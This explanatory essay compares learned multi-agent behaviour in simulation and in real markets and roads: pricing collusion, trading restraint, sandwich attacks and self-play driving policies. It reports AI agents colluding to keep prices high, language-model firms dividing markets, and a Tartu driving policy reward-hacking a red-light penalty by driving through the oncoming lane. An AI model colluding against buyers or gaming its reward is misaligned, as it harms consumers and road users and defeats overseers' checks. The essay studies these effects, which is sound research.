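Pricing software allows a better comparison between simulation and reality than the AI-run shops do. Some economists have simulated sellers that learn to set prices, and others have measured how real prices changed when firms adopted pricing software.

Cooperation among sellers harms customers, as in the simulated cartels, and customers benefit when it breaks down into a price war. This complicates comparisons with Gathering, which has no customers, so nobody outside the game gains when the players fight. Anyone who claims that behaviour carries over from a pricing simulation therefore has to specify whether they mean how sellers treat each other or how they treat buyers.

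A price war is also only loosely comparable to tagging. In the best-known simulation, the lowest price allowed is well above cost, so no seller can drive a rival out of business by selling at a loss.

### A market with two sellers

That simulation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every period both set a price at the same time, and seller i then sells the quantity

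$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

A lower price attracts customers who would otherwise buy from the rival or buy nothing. The 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing. The seller's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, gives two reference points for this market. If the sellers each maximise their own profit in a single period, given the other's price, each charges about 1.473 and earns 0.223. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each charges 1.925 and earns 0.338. The demand formula gives the profits when one seller charges the high price and the other the low one.

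| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.925 | R = 0.338 | S = 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.473 | T = 0.368 | P = 0.223 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with both greed and fear. The sellers escape it by charging the high price, which raises their combined profit by 0.23. But the share of potential customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%. Consumer surplus, a standard measure of what buyers gain from a market, falls by 0.39, which is more than the increase in the sellers' profit.

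When the game repeats, the threat of retaliation can keep the price high. A seller that undercuts gains 0.03 in that period. If the rival responds by charging the low price for one period, the undercutter earns 0.223 in that period instead of 0.338, so it loses more than it gained. Many economists call high prices "collusion" only when such a threat supports them, because sellers might also charge high prices by mistake.

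### What the simulated sellers learned

The simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study use Q-learning, like the agents in Gathering, but with a table instead of a neural network. Each seller chooses among 15 prices and can see both sellers' prices from the previous period. Each therefore has 225 possible situations and 3,375 value estimates, one of which it updates each period. The sellers choose prices at random at first and gradually stop doing so. They can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

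The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and usually ended a session once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, π^N the competitive profit of 0.223 and π^M the monopoly profit of 0.338. The gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings for learning and exploration. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the gain averaged 85%, falling to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

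To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its price too, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases the price war was over after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically cost the seller 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting and then return to high prices.

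Learners of the same family, each rewarded only for its own success, attacked each other in Gathering but cooperated in the pricing simulation, although both are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Memory is a likely reason, since a pricing algorithm, unlike a Gathering agent, can respond to what its rival did last period. When the researchers removed the sellers' memory, prices fell close to the competitive level.

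Patience also made the sellers more cooperative, although it made agents in Gathering tag more. Reducing the sellers' discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 lowered the profit gain from over 80% to 16%. This fits poorly with a general forecast that reward-seeking agents become aggressive. It fits the middle view better, since the outcome seems to depend on whether agents can detect and respond to each other's moves. However, the two games differ in many other ways, and nobody has shown that changing this feature alone turns one result into the other.

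### Too slow to matter?

Learning took between 400,000 and several million periods, with an average of 850,000 for settings in the middle of the range. That average would equal about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, or 97 years if they changed them hourly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this slow learning is an open problem, but note that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete.

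In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in June 2026, den Boer and colleagues object that the algorithms learn to collude only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm would care very little about prices 400,000 periods from now. To collude, the firms must also commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though an alternative pricing rule earns more. Den Boer and colleagues think that so much synchronisation would itself suggest a cartel agreement between people.

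Firms can train their software in a simulator before using it, which may shorten the learning it needs in a real market but probably won't eliminate it. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained seller with a new rival, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that is still thousands of periods.

Another reply is that better algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests a more advanced kind of reinforcement learning in the same market and finds that it can reach collusive prices much sooner, with each seller responding optimally to the other, though only in some runs. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. That limits how far the 2020 experiment applies to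 today's markets, but it doesn't show that the software in use is any less prone to collude than Q-learning.

### High prices by mistake

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that learning algorithms operating batteries soon behaved as if they were colluding. They suggest that poor exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. An ordinary Q-learner revises its estimate of how profitable a price is only when it tries that price. If it last tried undercutting while its rival was also charging low prices at random, undercutting looked unprofitable, and it may never try again. Two such sellers can stay at high prices because neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable.

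If pricing algorithms only seem to collude, and do so by mistake, smarter software should help buyers. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that some high prices are mistakes and others are sustained by punishment. They simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and for which buyers will pay up to 2. The sellers had no memory, so punishment was impossible and high prices could only be a mistake. Some sellers started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn and switched to another price when one earned less than estimated. Their prices settled well above cost. Sellers that explored at random mostly settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.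 But when the random explorers had a memory and gave enough weight to future profits, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. Poor exploration therefore explains some of the high prices in this literature, but probably not all of them.

The dispute has since moved to the punishment itself. In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market and obtained both the high prices and the price war after a forced cut. They then froze the policies and tested them further:

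- When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. The recovery after a price cut would therefore have followed any other disturbance too.
- The one-period cut from the 2020 test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, which they calculated exactly for each rival, raised profits by an average of 17.5%.

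Calvano and colleagues knew of the first two patterns. In 2020 they reported that 92% of sessions returned to their usual prices from any starting point, which they took as a sign of robust cooperation. In 2023 they called the punishment of price rises puzzling, but noted that some standard collusive strategies also punish price rises.

The third result is the most damaging, because a threat deters cheating only if it makes cheating unprofitable. It also conflicts with the 2020 paper, which found that in about half of sessions neither seller could have done better against the other, and that the average loss from imperfect play was about 0.2%. The difference may come partly from training, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a fixed two million steps with regular restarts and trained only five pairs in the original way. The audit makes a good case that a price war after one forced cut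 does not prove deterrence, but it is less clear how easily a clever rival could exploit these sellers.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) deals with high prices that need no threat. Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers deter each other or miss an opportunity, but the cause matters a great deal for forecasting. A seller that is missing an opportunity may lose out as soon as a competitor installs better software, while sellers that deter each other could keep prices high even after all of them have upgraded.

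### Pricing policies among strangers

A firm could install a pricing policy trained in simulation, so researchers can test the most literal kind of carry-over, in which the same policy moves from simulation to a real market. That test made no sense for policies trained in Gathering.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this test by pairing frozen sellers from separate training runs. They scored prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). Sellers that had trained together scored 0.669, while sellers from separate runs scored 0.134, which is 80% lower. The price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.53. The market, products and learning method were unchanged, so the fall came from the change of partner alone. In an earlier experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, collusion also broke down when policies moved from training to market.

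The sellers had apparently learned a convention between two particular partners. A firm that let its software keep learning after installation might recover the high prices, but if prices changed hourly, even 10,000 periods of relearning would take more than a year.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known field evidence in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers looked in each station's price record for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change, in patterns typical of such software. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widespread, which supports the method, though some stations may still be misclassified.

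Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might adopt it just when its local market was changing for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, since those decisions should depend less on conditions at any one location.

In the working-paper version of Assad's study, adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations that had a competitor in their local market. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted but rose by 28% when both did, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10.

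If the software raised margins simply by judging demand better, it should also have raised them for stations without competitors and for lone adopters in two-station markets. Margins did not rise in either case, so something about the interaction between two programs seems to have weakened competition.

The data do not show what that something was, because Assad and colleagues could see prices but not the software behind them. They could not tell whether a station's program learned by trial and error or followed rules written by a person. A program with a fixed rule to follow its rival's price increases might produce the same pattern. Competing stations might also have bought from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, discuss the concern that a shared supplier could act as the hub of a cartel whose members never contact one another. The researchers say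 they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies involved.

The petrol study therefore supports transfer in a limited sense. Prices rose in simulation when two learning programs faced each other, and margins rose in Germany when two competing stations both used software. In the simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the average pair charged a margin about 64% above the competitive one, compared with 28% at the petrol stations, but the simulated customers were invented and there was no reason to expect the same figure. Someone who holds the middle view would be satisfied that both results moved in the same direction. A sceptic can reply that economists expected coordination to need both sides long before anyone simulated it, so the petrol data would look the same if nobody had ever tried Q-learning.

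### Online sellers and the law

The question matters beyond petrol because automated pricing is common online. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Den Boer and colleagues mention reports of raised prices where algorithmic sellers compete on Amazon and the Dutch site Bol.com. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues concede that such field studies typically can't identify what caused the high prices.

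Court cases so far do not show whether pricing algorithms learn to collude in real markets. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the algorithmic pricing cases brought in the United States fit the "agreement paradigm", in which the law looks for an agreement between competitors. Such cases can show that people used software to run a cartel, but not that the software learned to form one. High prices that algorithms reach without communicating are generally lawful in the United States, so a plaintiff would have little to gain by suing over them. The absence of cases about autonomous collusion is therefore not evidence that it doesn't happen.

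Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could take the algorithms from firms under suspicion and test them in a replica of their market, which would provide the information missing from the petrol study. The results for programs paired with strangers suggest that investigators would need to test the competing programs together, since a program that looks harmless with a new partner may behave differently with its usual one.

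### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because their training text covers cartels before they set any prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) raised the possibility of collusion among such models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a later experiment in which language models with a lasting memory ran firms that sold several products. They divided the market without communicating directly, each concentrating on certain products. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena and the price floors in Anthropic's experiment formed quickly too, although those agents could send each other messages.

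Buyers may also come to rely on AI agents. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on shopping assistants built on language models. In that work, without any agreement, sellers and the platform hosting them independently learned strategies that together exploited the assistants' biases and left consumers worse off.

None of these experiments involved real customers. The petrol stations adopted their software years before language models could set prices, so the field evidence does not cover the programs that colluded fastest in simulation.

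### Traders that learn to hold back

Financial markets suit slow-learning algorithms better, because prices there change so often that millions of periods can pass in days or hours. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that have private information about an asset's value and learn how much to trade on that information.

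In a simplified example, two traders know that a share is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit either buys pushes the price up by 1. If both buy 2.5 units, the price rises by 5, which leaves a profit of 5 per unit, and each trader earns 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. If both buy 3.33 units, the price rises by 6.67 and each earns 11.1. A trader that buys 3.33 while the other buys 2.5 earns 13.9 and leaves the other with 10.4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means buying less than the amount that would earn a trader the most individually.

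Here too, other people benefit when the agents fail to cooperate. If both traders buy heavily, the price moves two thirds of the way to the share's true value. It moves only halfway if they restrain their buying, so other investors trade at a less accurate price.

Dou and colleagues found that their learning traders sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. One of the two mechanisms they identify is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until a price movement suggests that another trader has not, then trade heavily for a while. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, contrasts this with an "experience-based equilibrium", in which each trader's behaviour is the best it can do according to its own experience. That experience may be incomplete, a point similar to the argument about poor exploration in pricing.

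Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. This resembles the complaint about "aggression" in Gathering, and the same answer applies because the cost to other investors doesn't depend on the traders' intent. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a simulated market. It shows that trading algorithms that learn can end up holding back, but not that any trading firm's software has done so.

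### Sandwich attacks

Some trading programs already exploit other traders in real-money markets. The clearest example is the sandwich attack, which occurs on blockchain exchanges, where traders swap digital assets through a shared public ledger. On many of these exchanges, a pool of two assets replaces a human dealer. The pool sets its price by a formula, commonly one that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Orders are often public shortly before the network executes them, and a program can pay to have its own order executed first.

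Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and somebody places an order to buy $10,000 worth of tokens. Leaving fees aside, the buyer should get 90.9 tokens. An attacking program detects the order and buys $10,000 worth first, which raises the price. The victim's order then goes through at the higher price, so the victim gets only 75.8 tokens, and the purchase raises the price again. The attacker immediately sells its tokens for about $11,800, a profit of about $1,800.

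This is aggression in the sense that it damages another agent, and scarcity makes it more rewarding, as in Gathering. In a pool half the size, the same order moves the price further and the same attack earns about $3,240. But the attacker needs its victim to keep trading, whereas a Gathering agent gained by removing its rival from play. Traders can also protect themselves by capping the price they will accept, so that their order fails if an attacker pushes the price above the cap.

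People designed these programs to carry out sandwich attacks. The attacks are therefore good evidence that somebody will build a predatory agent when the victims are exposed, the attacker is hard to identify and the profit is immediate, but not that an agent learns to prey on others by itself. If a trading program trained only to make money worked out the attack without being shown it, that would be much closer to what happened in Gathering.

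## Driving policies in simulation and on the road

Engineers often hope to install driving policies trained in simulation in real cars, so driving, like pricing, allows a test of the most literal kind of carry-over. Closing a gap in traffic is also a mild form of aggression, since it blocks another car from entering.

### Who goes first at a merge

Suppose two lanes narrow to one, and two cars reach the merge side by side. Each driver can leave room for the other or close the gap to the car ahead. The invented figures below show how many seconds a driver loses.

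| | Other driver leaves room | Other driver closes up |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves room | R = −2 | S = −5 |
| Driver closes up | T = 0 | P = −4 if both only have to brake |

Choosing whether to close up or leave room is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Closing up saves a driver 2 seconds if the other driver leaves room and 1 second if the other doesn't, so both close up and lose 4 seconds each instead of 2. Lane changes pose a similar problem, and so do unprotected left turns, in which a driver crosses oncoming traffic that has no signal to stop. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) describes driving as a series of social dilemmas for this reason. If all drivers were purely selfish, nobody would brake for a turning car, and congestion would get worse for everyone.

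Traffic differs from Gathering in that a collision hurts both sides. Suppose that when both drivers close up, they crash one time in 1,000, and each loses 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) in a crash. That adds an average loss of 10 seconds, so P drops to about −14 and the game becomes Chicken. Giving way and losing 5 seconds is now better against a driver who closes up. With these figures, a crash risk of just over one in 10,000 removes the fear motive. The greed motive remains, because closing up is still better against a driver who leaves room.

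Traffic law also assigns priority, and a priority rule is much easier to maintain in Chicken than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one driver has priority and the other expects that driver to use it, the second driver is better off giving way even if no police are watching. In the version without crashes, the second driver would still save a second by closing the gap, so breaking the rule would have to be penalized.

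Removing a rival is also less useful on a road. Tagging a player in Gathering left more apples for the other player, whereas a disabled car blocks the lane. And most of the other drivers are people, who did not learn to drive alongside the policy and may expect different behavior from it.

### Measuring how selfishly people drive

Schwarting and colleagues estimated how much weight drivers give to each other's interests. They used social value orientation, the trait that Saponara and colleagues tried to measure in language models with a questionnaire. It is an angle φ that combines a driver's own reward, r₁, with the other driver's, r₂:

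$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

A driver at 0° cares only about its own reward. A driver at 45° weighs both rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and one at 90° cares only about the other driver's reward. A driver at −45° is competitive and cares only about how much its reward exceeds the other driver's.

In the merging example, a driver who expects the other to leave room will also leave room if 3 sin φ > 2 cos φ, or φ is above about 34°. A prosocial driver therefore makes room and a selfish one doesn't. The competitive driver is the most worrying case, because the risk of a crash doesn't deter a driver who cares only about the difference between the two drivers' losses. If the other driver closes up, giving way leaves the competitive driver 5 seconds behind, while closing up too leaves them level, because both lose 14. Hammond and colleagues' concern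 about selecting AI systems by relative performance would apply strongly here, since a policy rewarded for beating other cars may lack the reason to avoid crashes that a policy rewarded for its own journey has.

To estimate real drivers' angles, Schwarting and colleagues used recordings of 92 merges on a US highway. They predicted the path a driver would take at each angle and selected the angle whose path best matched the car's actual path. Updating the angle during the merge reduced the error in predicted positions by 25%, compared with a method that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Part of that improvement came from modelling the drivers as players in a game. Compared with a game in which everybody is selfish, the estimated angles reduced the error by about a fifth.

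Merging drivers were more competitive than the others, and the difference was statistically significant. But the angle changed quickly. In one merge, a driver refused to let another car in, dropped back a few seconds later to make room, then closed the gap again once the car had merged. An angle that changes this fast describes how a driver is acting at that moment better than it describes a lasting disposition. A merging driver is also running out of lane, and the model may count the need to merge as competitiveness. The result fits the middle view.

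Schwarting and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use the formula to make a self-driving car prosocial, or to let it become more competitive while it merges. In either case, people would choose how selfish the car is.

### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map at once. One neural network controlled all of them and learned from all their experience. A full training run simulated 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

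Each agent earned reward for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating or changing its acceleration too sharply. The researchers randomised the weight of each reward term for each agent. The network received the reward weights of the agent it was controlling but not those of the agents around it.

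Depending on these weights, some agents drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the flow of traffic. The researchers could also change an agent's driving style after training, for instance by lowering the weight on red lights. They did not program the individual manoeuvres, but the aggressive driving came from their design rather than from competition among careful drivers.

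The behaviour that did emerge was mostly orderly. Agents learned to take turns at merges and to resolve gridlock, although each was trying to maximise its own reward. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After a billion steps of experience, only agents on the right got through, but after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, all of them reliably did. The agents took a long time to learn to merge, which is similar to Wolfpack, where cooperation was the harder skill, though part of the difficulty in merging was probably just steering across several lanes.

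This is evidence against a general forecast of aggression, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim about incentives, because the reward penalised collisions directly. The agents also shared one network, as in Guo and colleagues' Harvest games, so none could learn an advantage over the others.

In a long simulated test with the weights set to put safety first for every driver, agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who are tired, drunk or in a hurry, while every driver in the simulation was careful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world until they have been transferred there.

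### What the policies learned about giving way

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, aiming eventually to put a policy on a car there. Their two networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better studied one had only 57 years of simulated driving. It scored 29 out of 100 on a standard set of test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy, so some of its faults may come from too little training.

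The researchers then staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, even though the other car had a stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

The agents had learned to avoid the worst outcome in Chicken without following the legal rule about who goes first. They apparently relied on other cues, which worked because both cars had the same policy. The reward did not penalise crossing a stop line, so nothing in training favoured the legal rule over any other. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and a human on the side road might be puzzled when the other car stopped. The simulated sellers that lost their high prices when paired with strangers had a similar problem.

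The policy often relied too heavily on unfamiliar cars to cooperate, which Sisask and colleagues list among its main failures. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The passing and oncoming cars both braked, and then neither did anything to clear the road.

Random reward weights also made some of the Tartu agents more willing to crash, which harmed careful drivers too. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, though fewer than one in five pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. The other driver's penalty made little difference. Because avoiding a crash depends on both drivers, a careful policy only partly protects a vehicle from a reckless driver.

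Some violations came from a loophole in the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane. This is dangerous, but the policy learned to do it because it avoided a penalty, not because it obstructed anyone.

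Human driving data may reduce the mismatch between simulated and human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both methods move the policy towards human conventions, which presumably include some impatience.

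### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

The closest thing to a transfer test on a public road took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 in Nashville. The CIRCLES consortium of universities and other partners wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and those behind brake in turn. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that the experiment put reinforcement-learning controllers on 100 vehicles, and calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles for this purpose.

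*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how researchers trained such a controller in simulation. A lead car repeated the recorded movements of a real car on Interstate 24. The learning car drove behind it, typically followed by 24 cars controlled by a model of human driving. The learning car had to absorb the lead car's speed changes so that the cars behind would use less energy. The researchers trained it on 50-second pieces of just four recordings, chosen because they contained traffic waves.

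*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers drove on two fixed routes on the real highway. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles filmed the traffic on the monitored stretch.

The deployment shows that engineers can put a controller trained in simulation on real cars among ordinary drivers. But the experiment could not have shown aggression carrying over. The controller was trained to benefit the cars behind it. The simulated road had a single lane, so the learning car never had to decide whether to let another car in. It was also the only learner in its group, so it had no rivals adapting to it.

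This work is better described as a test of whether cooperative driving, rather than aggression, carries over from simulation. That is harder in real traffic, because a car that leaves a gap to absorb a stop-and-go wave gives drivers in the next lane room to cut in. The simulator had only one lane, so a controller that did well in training could be less effective on a highway.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* also describes a smaller experiment at a roundabout on a scaled-down test track. A policy trained with random errors in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without them. Even a cooperative policy may therefore need deliberate preparation to work outside its simulator.

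### Robotaxis that became more assertive

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that engineers had been testing such behaviour. He argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers.

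*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports further examples in and around San Francisco, including an illegal U-turn and a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) also attributes the change to adjusted programming.

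The word "aggressive" in that headline covers different kinds of conduct. A car that waits indefinitely behind a parked delivery lorry delays everyone behind it, so going around the lorry can benefit other drivers too. Accelerating close to a pedestrian saves the passenger a second or two by putting someone else at risk, which is closer to defection. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, but this company figure doesn't measure how often the cars intimidate people without hitting them.

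People at Waymo decided that the cars should be more assertive and changed the software, whereas nobody requested the tagging in Gathering. The change therefore isn't evidence that aggression learned through competition carries over to the road.

A supporter of the forecast could reply that competition leads engineers to make cars more assertive. One frequent passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymo for trips downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, but now takes them there. If passengers prefer assertive cars, companies have a reason to build them, much as the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' work switched to assistants that earned more. This seems plausible, but Waymo said it made the change because of disruption to traffic, and one passenger's preference doesn't show that the company was responding to the market. Pedestrians, who bear some of the risk, have no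 say as customers and must rely on regulators.

Regulators have been investigating Waymo's cars, mainly over school buses. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law near its buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix, which it said it had finished installing by mid-November. Most of the violations happened after that. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. A separate investigation began in January after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

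The best documented of these violations points to human error rather than more assertive programming. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. It queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The car had still shown more caution than the five other vehicles that also passed the bus.

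Violations continued after the recall, so engineers who choose a car's behaviour may not always be able to change it back, even when the company can update every car in its fleet.

### Cautious cars and rival fleets

Drivers could take advantage of a car that always gives way. In the merging example, closing the gap on such a car saves 2 seconds with no risk of a crash. Schwarting and colleagues write that conservative driving leaves self-driving cars vulnerable to aggressive people, but they did not test this. They cite an analysis of incidents in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes. These crashes often happened because the car did something the driver did not expect, so they are evidence that drivers were confused rather than that they were exploiting the car's caution.

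None of these experiments or reports describes two learning fleets escalating against each other. A driver told Bindley she had seen two Waymo cars weaving through a tunnel, but both belonged to the same company. The Gigaflow and Tartu agents learned together, but in simulation and under a single policy. A real case would require two companies whose cars meet often and whose software adapts to those meetings.

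If that happened, the aggression might be one-sided, unlike the mutual tagging in Gathering. When one fleet never gives way, the other does better to yield and lose 5 seconds at each merge than to risk a crash. The first fleet would save time, and its cars might hardly ever collide with anyone. The crash statistics that regulators already collect would then not reveal the aggression, and an investigator would have to count how often each company's cars gave way.

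## What evidence would decide the question

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the same AI agents attack rivals both in a game and in a deployment, so supporters of the forecast, sceptics and people in between can each explain most of the existing evidence. The table lists, from strongest to weakest, five kinds of study that could help decide between these views.

| Study | Comparison it needs | Who holds the data |
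|---|---|---|
| Predictions made before a deployment | forecasts by people who have not seen the game | operator of the shared system |
| One model in a game, a realistic simulation and live work | the same model when no rival is in its way | AI developer and the business using the model |
| Random changes to scarcity or to agents' powers | agents on the same system under unchanged conditions | operator of the shared system |
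| Ranking of many models in a game and in deployment | a ranking by general ability | developers and firms that use several models |
| Incident counts | similar systems without competing agents | operators, insurers and regulators |

Most of these records are confidential. An independent auditor could count the attacks inside a company and publish only the rates.

### Harmful acts per opportunity

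The most useful measure is probably the number of harmful acts towards other agents divided by the number of opportunities to commit one. A raw count of harmful acts would make a busy agent look more aggressive than an idle one. In the pool of computing time where several firms' agents can cancel one another's jobs, an agent has an opportunity whenever another firm's job occupies a processor it needs and it is able to cancel that job. Investigators should also record attempts and successes separately, since the 2017 measure counted shots rather than hits.

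A clean record can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an agent commits no harmful act in 300 independent opportunities. The highest true rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the p for which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate of harmful acts could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 opportunities a day would commit about 100 harmful acts daily. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in 10,000, investigators would need to observe about 30,000 opportunities without a harmful act.

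The opportunities must also be independent. This is a problem with copies of one model because they tend to act alike. If the 300 opportunities came from 30 episodes, and an agent that behaved well once in an episode always did so for the rest of it, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

### Predictions made before the deployment

The most convincing evidence would come from testing a prediction that researchers derive from a game and file with a third party before anyone sees how the deployed agents behave. For the computing pool, the researchers would choose the game, use it to predict how cancellations will change if capacity falls by half, and then check the prediction against the operator's logs.

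For the middle view to hold, the games only have to predict the direction correctly. If games that researchers had carefully matched to deployments got the direction wrong as often as right, that would count against both the middle view and the stronger forecast. If they got the direction right and also predicted the rate of attacks closely, the middle view would be too modest. One correct prediction of direction is weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time. Five independent guesses would all be right only about 3% of the time.

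To test Loukides's view that the incentives alone make the conduct predictable, researchers could ask economists to forecast it from a description of the rules, without seeing any results from the game. If these forecasts were as accurate as those based on the game's results, the game would have added no predictive value.

The best predictions to test are therefore those that most people would not already make. Almost anyone would guess that shortages cause conflict, but fewer would expect attacks to continue after the shortage ends, as they did in the common-pool game of Perolat and colleagues. Researchers could likewise predict that cancellations in a deployed system will stay high after the operator restores capacity.

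Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) set a precedent for stating in advance which results would refute a position, though their paper concerns agents' task performance rather than aggression. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, they argue that agents' rankings on standard tests transfer poorly to new conditions. They list the results their position requires and promise to publish it as refuted if controlled experiments don't produce them. For example, the correlation between the old and new rankings must stay below 0.85 in at least two of three tests.

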